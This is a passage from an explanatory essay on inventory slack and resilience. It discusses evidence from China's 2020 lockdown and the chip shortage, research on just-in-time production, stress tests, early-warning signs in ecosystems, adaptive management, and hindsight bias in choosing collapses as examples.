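China's lockdown in early 2020 is better evidence about stock, because it hit many firms at once and they had prepared differently. China closed factories about a month before most other countries imposed restrictions. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, compared French firms that had been importing from China with similar firms that had not. Between February and June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5% and their exports by 5% relative to the others. Firms with relatively large stocks coped better. The same researchers later wrote in *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024) that a high level of stock prevented a drop in exports.

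Buying from several countries helped only when the parts were standardised, because a second supplier is little use if its parts don't fit the product. From March the pandemic also disrupted factories outside China, so alternative suppliers were affected too. The firms with large stocks may have been better managed in other ways, but this is still stronger evidence than the story of a single fire.

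However, stock can't make up for a lasting lack of production. In late 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked companies about the worldwide shortage of computer chips. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' typical stock of the hardest chips to obtain had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. With so little stock, an American factory could be stopped by a closure of two or three weeks at a foreign chip plant. Stock was low partly because buyers had been using it up during the shortage. The main bottleneck was the capacity to make chips. Existing plants had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and new ones take years to build.

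According to the same responses, demand was as much as 17% above its 2019 level. If supply had stayed at its 2019 level, a 40-day stock would have covered the gap for about eight months. That is long enough to redesign some products but too short to build a chip plant. Other firms had taken over production of brake valves, but they couldn't do the same for chips because general-purpose machines can't make them.

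*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) examines how firms with low stock fare in ordinary and bad years, using data on about 2,500 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1971 to 2019. Roughly 185 of them had adopted just-in-time production. After adopting it, firms had 13% less stock relative to sales and 9% higher sales. Adopters' sales growth also varied 17% less than other firms'. But when bad weather struck a supplier, adopters' sales fell 8.6% further than other firms' in one comparison. In another, with fewer controls, the difference was 2.5% and could have been due to chance. The results don't prove that just-in-time production caused any of these differences, since better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it.

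Ortiz then built a model of the economy to estimate the trade-off. Firms in the leaner economy make 8.8% more profit in normal times than firms in a version based on the 1970s and 1980s, but output falls more than twice as far when deliveries are disrupted. With 8.8% more profit each year, a firm could lose a whole extra year's profit about once every 11 years and be no worse off, provided that it survived the bad year. The size of the trade-off is uncertain. *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, compared economies with and without just-in-time production. It found that firms were worth only 1.3% more with it, while the fall in output was about 15% deeper.

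### Finding weaknesses before they matter

In a *stress test*, people specify a bad event and calculate whether the system would survive it. The test is most useful when it covers the event that happens. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 but needed a rescue three months later. The test had measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia could not get enough short-term funding. Working backwards, by asking what would force a bank to close, can reveal dangers that a standard list of bad events leaves out.

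Exercises test a real system instead of a calculation. A hospital can switch off the mains on a quiet morning and see whether its generators start. Staff also get practice. But a few successes prove little about rare failures. Thirty independent drills without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

A lake or fish stock close to a tipping point may also show statistical warning signs, because it recovers more slowly from disturbances and so fluctuates more. If a fraction $a$ of each deviation remains a year later, the variance is proportional to $1/(1-a^2)$. As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples and each year becomes more like the last. Stephen Carpenter and other ecologists tested this idea by gradually adding predatory bass to one lake while leaving a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signs appeared more than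 a year before the food web had finished changing.

Most managers have less data. With 30 yearly measurements, an estimate of $a$ near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a manager could easily miss a rise to 0.7. Rougher weather alone can also raise the variance, and a manager who smooths out fluctuations can hide the warning signs altogether. These signs do not appear before a sudden shock such as the Aisin fire.

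False alarms are common when few systems are in danger. Suppose 10 of 200 lakes are close to tipping, and a test detects 80% of them but gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy ones. It will flag 8 lakes in danger and 19 healthy ones. That is accurate enough for deciding where to send a biologist, but not for banning fertiliser around all 27.

### Learning by deliberate variation

Managers can also find out how a system responds by trying different policies in different places and monitoring the results. Ecologists call this *adaptive management*, and Holling helped develop it. For example, a forest agency unsure how much undergrowth to clear could clear a lot in some valleys and little in others. The agency would then avoid making the same mistake everywhere, and it could compare the valleys to see which policy works better.

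Few managers seem to have fully practised adaptive management. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on it, but only 61 explicitly claimed to put it into practice. These described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Westgate and colleagues write that the approach has arguably "only rarely succeeded" in improving outcomes for biodiversity, although a small and growing number of projects have applied it effectively. Another review, *Adaptive management where are we now*, quotes researchers who disagree about whether its use is spreading, and one paper that reports high failure rates.

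A search of published articles misses managers who experiment without writing about it, and a low success rate doesn't show that ordinary management does better. But *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) also reports that most projects were short, which is a serious problem when natural variation is large. If fish numbers in a river fluctuate by 20% from year to year, reliably detecting a 10% difference between two policies takes about 125 yearly measurements. An agency with one river would need more than a century, while one with 20 similar rivers would need six or seven years. An agency that can fund only three years of monitoring will probably learn little about an effect of this size.

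### Waste, and collapses chosen in hindsight

Critics of slack point out that it can hide waste. A factory with a month's stock can leave an unreliable machine unrepaired for years, because the stock keeps the line running when the machine fails. ESCP's *How firms (often irrationally) adjust to major disruptive events*, a business school's account of research on rare disasters, reports a warning that inefficient stock may consume more resources than it protects. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, some firms built up their stocks, but Toyota said it would keep its low-stock strategy.

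Managers can often tell useful slack from waste by asking which disturbance it is for and then trying to use it. Empty hospital beds don't help in an epidemic without nurses to staff them. Spare valves can also be the wrong type. Aisin made over 100 main types, so even ten days' stock could have run out of some while others sat on the shelf. One suggestion after the fire was to reduce the number of types, which would have made each valve in stock more useful and made it easier for other factories to take over production.

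A more serious objection is that people choose famous collapses as examples because they know how they ended. News outlets also report a factory that stops overnight more readily than one that loses a little money each year. Suppose that over ten years, sudden shortages close 20 of 1,000 firms with low stock and 5 of 1,000 firms with high stock, while the cost of holding stock gradually closes another 40 of the firms with high stock. A book about dramatic failures would contain mostly firms with low stock, although firms with high stock closed more than twice as often.

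Hindsight can also make slack look less useful than it was. If a spare generator keeps a hospital running through a power cut, few people outside the hospital hear of it, and an accountant may see only a machine that ran for four hours in ten years. The French study avoids both biases better than a collection of stories, because it groups firms by the stock they held before the lockdown and counts those that came through it well. To settle how much stock is worth holding, researchers would need to follow such firms through ordinary years too, and include those that closed.
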